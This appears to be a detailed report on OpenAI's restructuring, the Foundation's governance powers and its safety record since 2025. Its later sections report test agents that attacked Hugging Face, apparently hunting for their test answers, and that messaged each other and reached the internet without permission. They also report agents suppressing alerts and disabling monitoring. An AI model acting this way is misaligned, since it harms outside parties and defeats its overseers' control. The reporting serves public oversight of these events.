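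Comparing the old terms with the new ones requires an estimate of how much investors and employees could have earned before they reached their caps. The financial columnist Matt Levine once put the total at about $272 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The table below uses that estimate and assumes that a company's value equals everything it will ever pay out. Under the old terms, it assumes that investors and employees would have collected the first $272 billion and the nonprofit would have received the rest. This leaves out the nonprofit's own capped stake, which would have added to its share. Under the new terms, the table assumes that the Foundation keeps 26%, although selling new shares to others would reduce that percentage. It also leaves out the Foundation's warrant.

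| Value of the company | Investors and employees, old terms | Nonprofit, old terms | Foundation, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $272 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $272 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $272 billion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $272 billion | $4,728 billion | $1,300 billion |

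On these assumptions, the new terms are better for the nonprofit only if the company ends up worth less than about $368 billion. The new stake has value even if OpenAI does only fairly well, and the Foundation can sell shares now to pay for grants. The old claim would have paid nothing until investors and employees had collected $272 billion, after which the nonprofit would have received every further dollar.

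OpenAI's valuation in October 2025 was $500 billion, including the nonprofit's interest. The $500 billion row alone is not enough to compare the nonprofit's old claim with its new stake, because a valuation is an average over many possible futures. If OpenAI had an even chance of ending up worthless or worth $1 trillion, its average value would be $500 billion, but the old claim would be worth half of $728 billion, or $364 billion, against $130 billion for the new stake. Greater uncertainty about OpenAI's future therefore increased what the nonprofit lost by giving up its old claim.

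This result depends on the estimate of the caps, which may be too low. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's figure was low even when he made it, and OpenAI has raised more money since. If the caps totaled $500 billion, the old claim in the example would fall to $250 billion, still well above $130 billion. The exchange would break even only if the caps totaled $740 billion.

The warrant makes up some of the gap between the old and new terms, but probably not most of it. Obsolete reports that a person involved in the negotiations told The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a $5 trillion valuation. At that valuation, the gap in the table is about $3.4 trillion.

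### The dispute over the price

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed the restructuring closely, calls the recapitalization a theft of more than $250 billion and says more than $500 billion is plausible. Before the deal closed, he argued that a fair exchange would give the nonprofit more than half the shares. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, wrote that, from the public's point of view, OpenAI might be one of the worst-performing nonprofits in history.

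Some of the criticism applies better to the abandoned plan, because the nonprofit kept the right to choose the directors. Mowshowitz had argued that control alone should entitle the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company, which would be a strong objection if it had given up control. Musk's $97.4 billion offer was also for control. OpenAI's lawyers said it was irrelevant to a transaction in which control did not change hands, and they were right that the two prices are for different things. The case that the nonprofit got too little therefore depends mostly on the caps.

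OpenAI says the nonprofit's board had help from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. Her announcement gives no figure for what the nonprofit's old claim was worth, so outsiders cannot check her conclusion against the critics' calculations.

Altman defended removing the caps by arguing that they suited a world in which one company might dominate AI, not one with many strong competitors. If he was right, OpenAI was unlikely to earn enough for the caps to matter, so the nonprofit gave up little. But investors would then have gained little too. Obsolete infers from investors' insistence on removing the caps that they saw a real chance of reaching them.

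They may also have wanted shares that were easier to understand and sell. But OpenAI could have offered such shares to new investors while keeping the old caps, and Mowshowitz sees no reason why the nonprofit should have released earlier investors from their caps without compensation. Some investors could apparently have asked for their money back if OpenAI missed its restructuring deadline, with $26.6 billion at stake. Mowshowitz doubts they would have, because their investments had more than doubled in value.

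A better explanation for the price is that the nonprofit could not restructure alone. Microsoft could block the change, and the last $22.5 billion of SoftBank's investment depended on OpenAI completing it. The nonprofit's directors may reasonably have preferred a smaller share of a well-funded company to a larger share of one short of money. This helps explain their decision, but it does not show that $130 billion was a fair price for the nonprofit's old claim. On the available figures, the price looks low unless OpenAI had very little chance of becoming one of the most valuable companies in the world.

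Legal experts told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the law required OpenAI to prove the restructuring would advance its mission. Lovely suspects that the attorneys general accepted the restructuring for political reasons. Both are elected, and OpenAI's executives had reportedly discussed leaving California. Altman said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if sued. The first commitment in the memorandum is to keep both headquarters in the state, so Bonta evidently cared about where OpenAI was based, but this does not establish that he accepted a lower price in return.

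### How the attorneys general can enforce the conditions

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract between Bonta, on behalf of the people of California, and OpenAI's nonprofit. Alongside terms on who appoints directors and what the Safety and Security Committee may do, it gives California warning of changes that could undermine the deal. The Foundation must notify the attorney general in writing at least 21 days before it consents to any of the following:

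- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. The notice period gives California time to prepare a lawsuit but no power to veto the change. If the Foundation's directors decided to give up their right to appoint OpenAI Group's board, they could complete the change after three weeks unless a judge stopped them.

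Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines or automatic penalties for a breach, so the attorney general would have to ask a judge for a remedy. If OpenAI failed to give notice of a change, the judge could order it to give notice and put the change on hold. Reversing the recapitalization would be much harder, since investors have bought and sold shares on the assumption that it is valid. Bonta relied on what OpenAI had told his office when he agreed not to object, and he reserved all his other rights, so he could still sue over false information or the misuse of charitable assets.

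Some promises would also be easier to enforce than others. A judge can tell whether a notice arrived 21 days in advance. It would be harder to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens", because almost any measure might count.

The attorney general's staff can meet senior people at OpenAI Group every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year to learn of problems. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. But the company still supplies most of this information, and the meetings are of limited use if nobody there discloses that a model is dangerous.

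Jennings obtained largely the same commitments as a condition of her statement of no objection, including advance notice of significant governance changes. She can also use her general power to represent the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to the mission, which gives the attorneys general a continuing reason to intervene even though almost the same people sit on both boards.

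OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum by itself, because both parties must agree in writing. But a future attorney general could agree to cancel it or choose not to sue, and the memorandum gives members of the public no right to enforce it themselves.

### Musk's attempt at private enforcement

Musk sued in his own name, which the attorneys general had chosen not to do. He argued that his early donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI could use the money only for its original charitable purpose. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching that trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them.

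Musk's standing, his legal right to sue, was in dispute. He had asked California to make him a relator, a private person who sues with the attorney general's permission, but Bonta's office refused in April 2025. Musk therefore had to show that he had a trust of his own to enforce. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that he did not, because he had given his money without conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had earlier indicated that she could block the restructuring if Musk had standing.

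Musk asked for much more than the attorneys general had obtained. He wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the 2025 conversion undone, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The money would have doubled the nonprofit's wealth. Musk was also a competitor who stood to gain if OpenAI fell into disarray, and he had made his own bid for the nonprofit's assets. On 30 April 2026, his lawyers failed to object to a document, which made it possible to introduce potentially damaging evidence about the bid, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*.

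The case depended on when Musk had learned of the alleged breach. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, and he brought the federal case in August 2024, so he was too late if he had known of the breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit business had begun in 2019. Musk replied that he had found capped investments acceptable, and that the breach was complete only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the caps. That argument was awkward because OpenAI had told Bonta in May 2025 that the capped-profit structure was still in place. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that the judge twice declined to settle the question before trial and left it to the jury.

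On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Eddy later told The American Lawyer (2026) that the timing and merits defences had largely overlapped, because both relied on evidence that Musk had known for years that the mission would take billions of dollars. The jurors may well have found that evidence persuasive, but they did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped.

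Musk's lawsuit revealed information that the attorneys general's private negotiations had not. The case's documents and testimony provided much of what the public knows about the 2023 board crisis. But Musk won no money for the nonprofit and no limits on the company. The attorneys general obtained a stake for the nonprofit and enforceable promises from the company without a trial.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact, and what Musk knew before August 2021 is a question of fact.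 Even if Musk ultimately loses, the attorneys general could still bring their own case, because the verdict concerned only what Musk knew and when.

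## What powers does the OpenAI Foundation hold today?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can dismiss any of them, and one of its committees can stop the company from releasing a model. The Foundation no longer manages the business, as it did before the recapitalization. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so most of the Foundation's directors would have to use these powers against a board they belong to.

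### OpenAI's Class N shares

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group's board through OpenAI's Class N shares, which are unrelated to Anthropic's Class N. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors while the Foundation holds these shares. It can also remove directors, and OpenAI says it can do so at any time.

OpenAI Group's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Removing all nine directors would take them at least two years, and the Foundation alone would choose the replacements.

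Such a vote would be hard to win while the Foundation keeps its ordinary shares. If it still owns 26% of the company and opposes a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support the removal to reach two-thirds of the total. That would be impossible without Microsoft's roughly 27%. Not For Private Gain still warns that shareholders could single out directors who seem too attached to the mission, and that possibility might make a director more cautious even without a vote.

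Class N also gives the Foundation a veto over changes that would weaken its control. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it:

- changes its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sells the company or material assets
- issues more Class N shares
- creates other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for an existing class called Class B
- changes its charter or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

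*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that these rights do not depend on the Foundation's 26% stake. The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the whole board. But it would lose the 26% of votes it can use to protect a director, so other shareholders could remove one with the support of two-thirds of their own shares instead of nine-tenths. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

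The Foundation lost the power to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit before the recapitalization and once treated as central. According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation now has no special authority over AGI beyond choosing directors and approving decisions on safety and security.

### How the Safety and Security Committee could stop a release

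The Foundation exercises its most direct power through the Safety and Security Committee, which can act on a single model without replacing anybody. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not OpenAI Group's. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models robust. When Kolter joined in August 2024, the committee already included directors Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, according to OpenAI. Altman left the committee the next month. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026.

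Suppose OpenAI's testers estimated a one in a hundred chance that a new model would lead to a catastrophe. That estimate would first have to reach the committee. The memorandum lets Kolter attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He also receives whatever the company regularly sends its directors, plus anything else it sends them about AI safety and security. But if executives kept the estimate from the directors, he would not receive it under these rights.

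The committee could also seek information itself. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation free access to the research, models and employees it reasonably needs, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This is a strong right, but part-time directors would need staff to make much use of it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

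Once the committee knew of the estimate, it could require better safeguards or halt the release, even if the model passed the company's own risk thresholds. It would not need to show that anyone had broken a rule. The memorandum also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee's remit includes model development, so it could presumably object to how the company trains or tests a model well before release. Kolter has testified that the committee formally requested two delays.

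Nothing in the memorandum lets OpenAI Group's board overrule the committee, and Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the committee's authority over releases as final. But the Foundation's board, which set out the committee's powers in a written resolution in September 2024, can presumably amend that resolution or change the committee's members. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no notice period.

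So if Kolter refused to approve a release that most of the Foundation's directors wanted, they could probably get it approved by changing the committee. But the chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, which leaves only Christiano to replace Kolter unless the Foundation recruits someone or moves a director off the company's board. The directors would also owe a duty to the mission, and an attorney general could sue if they breached it. It is hard to tell exactly how a reversal would work, because OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the committee's contract.

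### The mission-only rule

On most matters, OpenAI Group's directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests, as at any public benefit corporation. On safety and security, under the company's charter, they must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ...". If releasing a dangerous model now would earn $20 billion more than waiting, the directors could not count shareholders' gain as a reason to release it, and a shareholder who sued over the lost money would in effect be complaining that they had followed the charter.

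The rule probably restricts directors less than it seems to, because the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity is so broad. A director could argue that the $20 billion would pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead. Either argument might be sincere and even correct, but a director could also use it to justify a decision made for money, and a court would struggle to tell the difference.

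The OpenAI Charter, a separate document from the corporate charter, is more specific about competition. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter. But the commitment is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so according to Not For Private Gain, it does not legally bind the company.

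It is also unclear which decisions the mission-only rule covers. Bracy and Orson Aguilar note that the corporate charter does not define safety and security decisions, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon would almost certainly count. Pricing and marketing decisions would normally fall under ordinary balancing. Lobbying decisions apparently do too, which Not For Private Gain criticizes.

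Contracts for computing power are harder to classify as business or safety decisions. They look like ordinary business, but a company that owes its suppliers large fixed payments is less able to hold back a product. OpenAI Group's directors could sign such a contract partly for shareholders' benefit and thereby make a later safety decision far more expensive.

### The directors of both boards

The Foundation added three directors in 2026, bringing its board to eleven. All nine of OpenAI Group's directors are among them.

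| Foundation director | Background | Role on OpenAI Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of the AI company Sierra | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Director |
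| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Director |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning professor | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Non-voting observer |

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Vélez built Nubank into the largest digital bank in Latin America, and Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including time as chief risk officer. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their appointments to a possible stock market debut in 2027. They have experience in finance and regulation, which a company preparing to list would want, but neither specializes in AI safety.

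Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. According to Jordan News, he has warned that AI could soon create a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and he believes the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

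Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, but according to the Foundation's notice, he is a director of the Foundation and only an observer at OpenAI Group. His role at the company matters because the memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, was not on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition about six weeks before the deadline.

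If the Foundation's eleven-member board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need four of the nine shared directors to vote with them. To remove someone from OpenAI Group's board, they would have to ask those directors to vote against a colleague or themselves.

### For and against shared directors

OpenAI says it shares directors between the boards to avoid "fragmented governance". There is a reasonable case for this. In 2022, two of the nonprofit's directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors who also sit on the company's board and regularly discuss its products and budget should be harder to surprise. They could also act faster, agreeing to delay a release at a Foundation board meeting and ordering the delay as company directors the same day. Two separate boards might still be arguing over the facts when the product is released.

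The usual objection is that the directors have duties to both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain questions whether even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two sets of duties separate. The duties should formally agree on safety, where the directors must put the mission first in both roles. They can conflict on other matters. If the Foundation wanted expensive research support from OpenAI Group without paying for it, the same nine people would be on both sides of the negotiation. The memorandum requires annual training on these duties, but one of the trainers is OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer.

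The Foundation's powers may also serve to protect its directors, because rights that let a board put the mission before profit can keep even a mediocre board in office. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the directors were loyal to the company first, the powers would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover, while Elon Musk was trying to buy the nonprofit's assets.

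I don't think the argument about knowledge is a strong reason to share *votes*, since Kolter already gets the company's board papers as an observer.

The Foundation could add more directors like him without losing much information. Speed is the better argument for shared directors, although they can approve a release as quickly as they can stop one.

### Directors' stakes in OpenAI's business partners

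Musk's lawsuit brought several directors' outside interests into the open. *OpenAI Report Card*, which a coalition critical of the company published in October 2026, draws on the court filings to describe three cases:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own shares in Cerebras.
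- OpenAI has been in talks to buy power from Helion, a fusion energy company in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which is one of OpenAI's business partners.

Altman holds a total of more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain adds that Vélez's and Vince's companies are customers important enough for OpenAI to profile on its website.

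Some of these interests are more worrying than others. A bank that uses OpenAI's models probably cares little about a six-month delay in the next one, while an investor in a chip supplier has more reason to want OpenAI to keep expanding. The coalition calls the pattern self-dealing, but owning a stake in a company does not prove that a director steered a contract to that company, and a director with a conflict can leave the room while the others vote.

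That remedy works better for a contract with Cerebras than for a decision to slow AI development, which could reduce OpenAI's demand for chips and power from many suppliers. If every director with an interest in OpenAI's growth stepped aside, few might remain. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and OpenAI Group's board decides which of its own members count as independent. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

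### The Foundation's $167 billion

The Foundation's own wealth also depends on OpenAI. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the Foundation had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That valuation is from 31 December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and consists of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, presumably the warrant from the recapitalization. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion.

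At the end-of-2025 valuation, a 10% fall in OpenAI's share price would cost the Foundation about $14 billion on its shares alone. That is more than 300 times the $41 million it gave in grants in 2025, and equals fourteen years of grants at $1 billion a year, the minimum it has since said it would reach. The mission-only rule should stop directors from weighing this loss in a safety decision, since the Foundation is a stockholder too. But a director could argue that having $14 billion less to spend on curing diseases would harm humanity, and that the loss therefore bears on the mission.

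The conflict is still milder than an investor's. The directors do not own the Foundation's money, and after a 10% fall it would have far more than it currently knows how to spend. The warrant may be a worse influence, because it pays nothing unless OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A gamble that might multiply the price by twenty or wipe it out is therefore better for the warrant's value than steady growth to nine times today's level. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. One six-month delay in 15 years would probably make little difference, but a policy of repeated delays might make a larger one.

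The Foundation could reduce its dependence on the share price by selling shares and investing the money elsewhere.

### Control after a stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. The memorandum does not end the Foundation's control when the company goes public, and the Class N rights continue for as long as the Foundation holds the shares. New investors would dilute its ordinary stake, but this alone would change little. If they bought new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%. Removing a director against its wishes would then take about 87% of the other shareholders' votes instead of 90%.

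A bigger uncertainty is whether the Foundation's board would agree to weaken the Foundation's rights, which it could do after giving California 21 days' notice. Investors or bankers might want a simpler structure. There is no public sign that the board plans to agree to one. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

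Bracy and Aguilar want the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. They say no charity of this kind has taken a company it controls public before, and that buyers may not realise the charity could sell its whole stake and still choose the board. They are concerned partly for investors, but the public would benefit from the same disclosures. OpenAI would have to explain the share classes and directors' interests in a prospectus, which might finally show what the committee's contract allows it to do.

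## Has the OpenAI Foundation restrained the company since 2025?

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has delayed some models, but OpenAI has not said which ones, for how long or at what cost. The company or its staff made the other safety decisions that have become public since the recapitalization, and the committee's only known role in them was to receive briefings and oversee one review. No public evidence shows that the Foundation has overridden investors.

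| Decision | Who made it | Known cost | Known role of the Foundation or its committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two delays to models, dates unknown | Safety and Security Committee | Unknown | Formally requested both |
| Continuing the tests that led to an attack on Hugging Face, June and July 2026 | Company staff | A break-in at another company | None before the attack, oversight of the review afterwards |
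| Training pause, August 2026 | The company | Two weeks of some training and a longer hold on the largest run | None |
| Training pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | The company | Eleven days of training and testing | None |
| New release reviews and safety cases, autumn 2026 | The company | Slower development | None |
| Dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026 | The company | Three specialists | None |

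### Two delays that the committee requested

The best evidence of restraint comes from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before a final review, that these questions had delayed the model too, and that nobody had pushed back.

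Kolter, who has no vote on the company's board, testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee's record. He gave no dates in the quoted passage, and the committee is more than a year older than the recapitalization, so one or both delays may have happened under the old structure.

The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Executives may respect the committee, or its requests may have caused them little inconvenience. Kolter's description would fit a two-month delay, but it would fit equally well a one-week wait for test results that the executives wanted anyway. The testimony shows that the committee can slow a release, but not that it could do so if executives objected.

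### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They were apparently looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, and its chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

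OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the tests resumed within days of the repair. The leaders who handled the crash did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

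The Foundation's powers helped little here because employees made the decisions. The mission-only rule binds directors, not staff, and there is no public sign that anyone had told the directors about the earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of them either. A committee that mainly reviews models before release could also easily miss the model most responsible, which OpenAI says was a research prototype it never meant to release.

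The committee appears in the public record only after the attack. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its review would proceed "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI also said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls that slowed research. It did not describe an order from the committee in either statement, and it did not mention the committee in its longer account in August.

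Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description, because it leaves out the power of the nonprofit's committee to stop a release. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so this may not be his full view.

### The August and September pauses

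On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. The company was also keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's caution to the attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

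OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters on the company's behalf. OpenAI has written of "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but has given no figures for them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the extra safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for development. The delay to products seems to have been short. Not For Private Gain reports that the largest run had restarted by 28 August. Astra had launched by 11 September, when Siddiqui's (2026) *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* described heavy demand for it.

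The second pause covered both training and testing of the most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The public learned of it several days after it began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported on 26 September that the decision had come hours after OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The committee has no documented role in ordering either pause or approving either restart.

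The pauses were probably more than publicity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the first one a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. But together the pauses lasted about 25 days, roughly a seventh of the six-month delay in the dangerous-model example, and OpenAI kept selling its existing products throughout.

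### Who decides under the new safety rules

OpenAI has since made it easier for its own staff to stop a model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures in which automated monitors alert internal teams to worrying behaviour, and the teams must pause the run unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November, a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

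The company is also introducing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft.

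These measures would have been useful in June, when staff let the tests continue. They do less to resolve a dispute in which executives want to release a model and the committee does not. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its safety rules from April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions. Not For Private Gain points out that these rules predate the recapitalization and do not reflect the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI began rewriting the rules in August.

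If the new version keeps the same order of decisions, the committee may often hear about a disagreement only after the executives have settled it. A safety case could help, because part-time directors can question a written argument more easily than raw test results, but they would need to receive it before the release date is fixed.

The August pause also depended on a policy that the company can change. Once a model reaches the Critical level, the 2025 rules require safeguards during development as well as at release. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules to comply with California and European law. Not For Private Gain found that this set omits the commitment to stop further development at that level, so the rules that expose OpenAI to penalties in California are the weaker ones.

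### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

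The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and answered that talking to METR was his job. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that METR had examined the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and that the three researchers had worked on the investigation. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

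Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow. Outsiders cannot judge without seeing the messages and the policies. The committee had its own reason to look into the case, because the Foundation has no known oversight staff and the committee depends on what the company's researchers and outside evaluators are willing to report. If researchers now hesitate before talking to METR, the committee is likely to learn less. There is no public sign that it reviewed the dismissals.

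### California's lawsuit against the Foundation and the company

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. He had announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

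In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

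Bonta relies on two state laws, neither of which is specifically about charities. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. In the complaint's introduction, he refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI" and does not accuse the Foundation or its committee of a separate failure. A court could therefore rule for California without deciding whether nonprofit control had worked. But Bonta still treats the Foundation as answerable for how the company tests its models by naming it as a defendant, and a court order against it would bind the body that appoints the company's directors.

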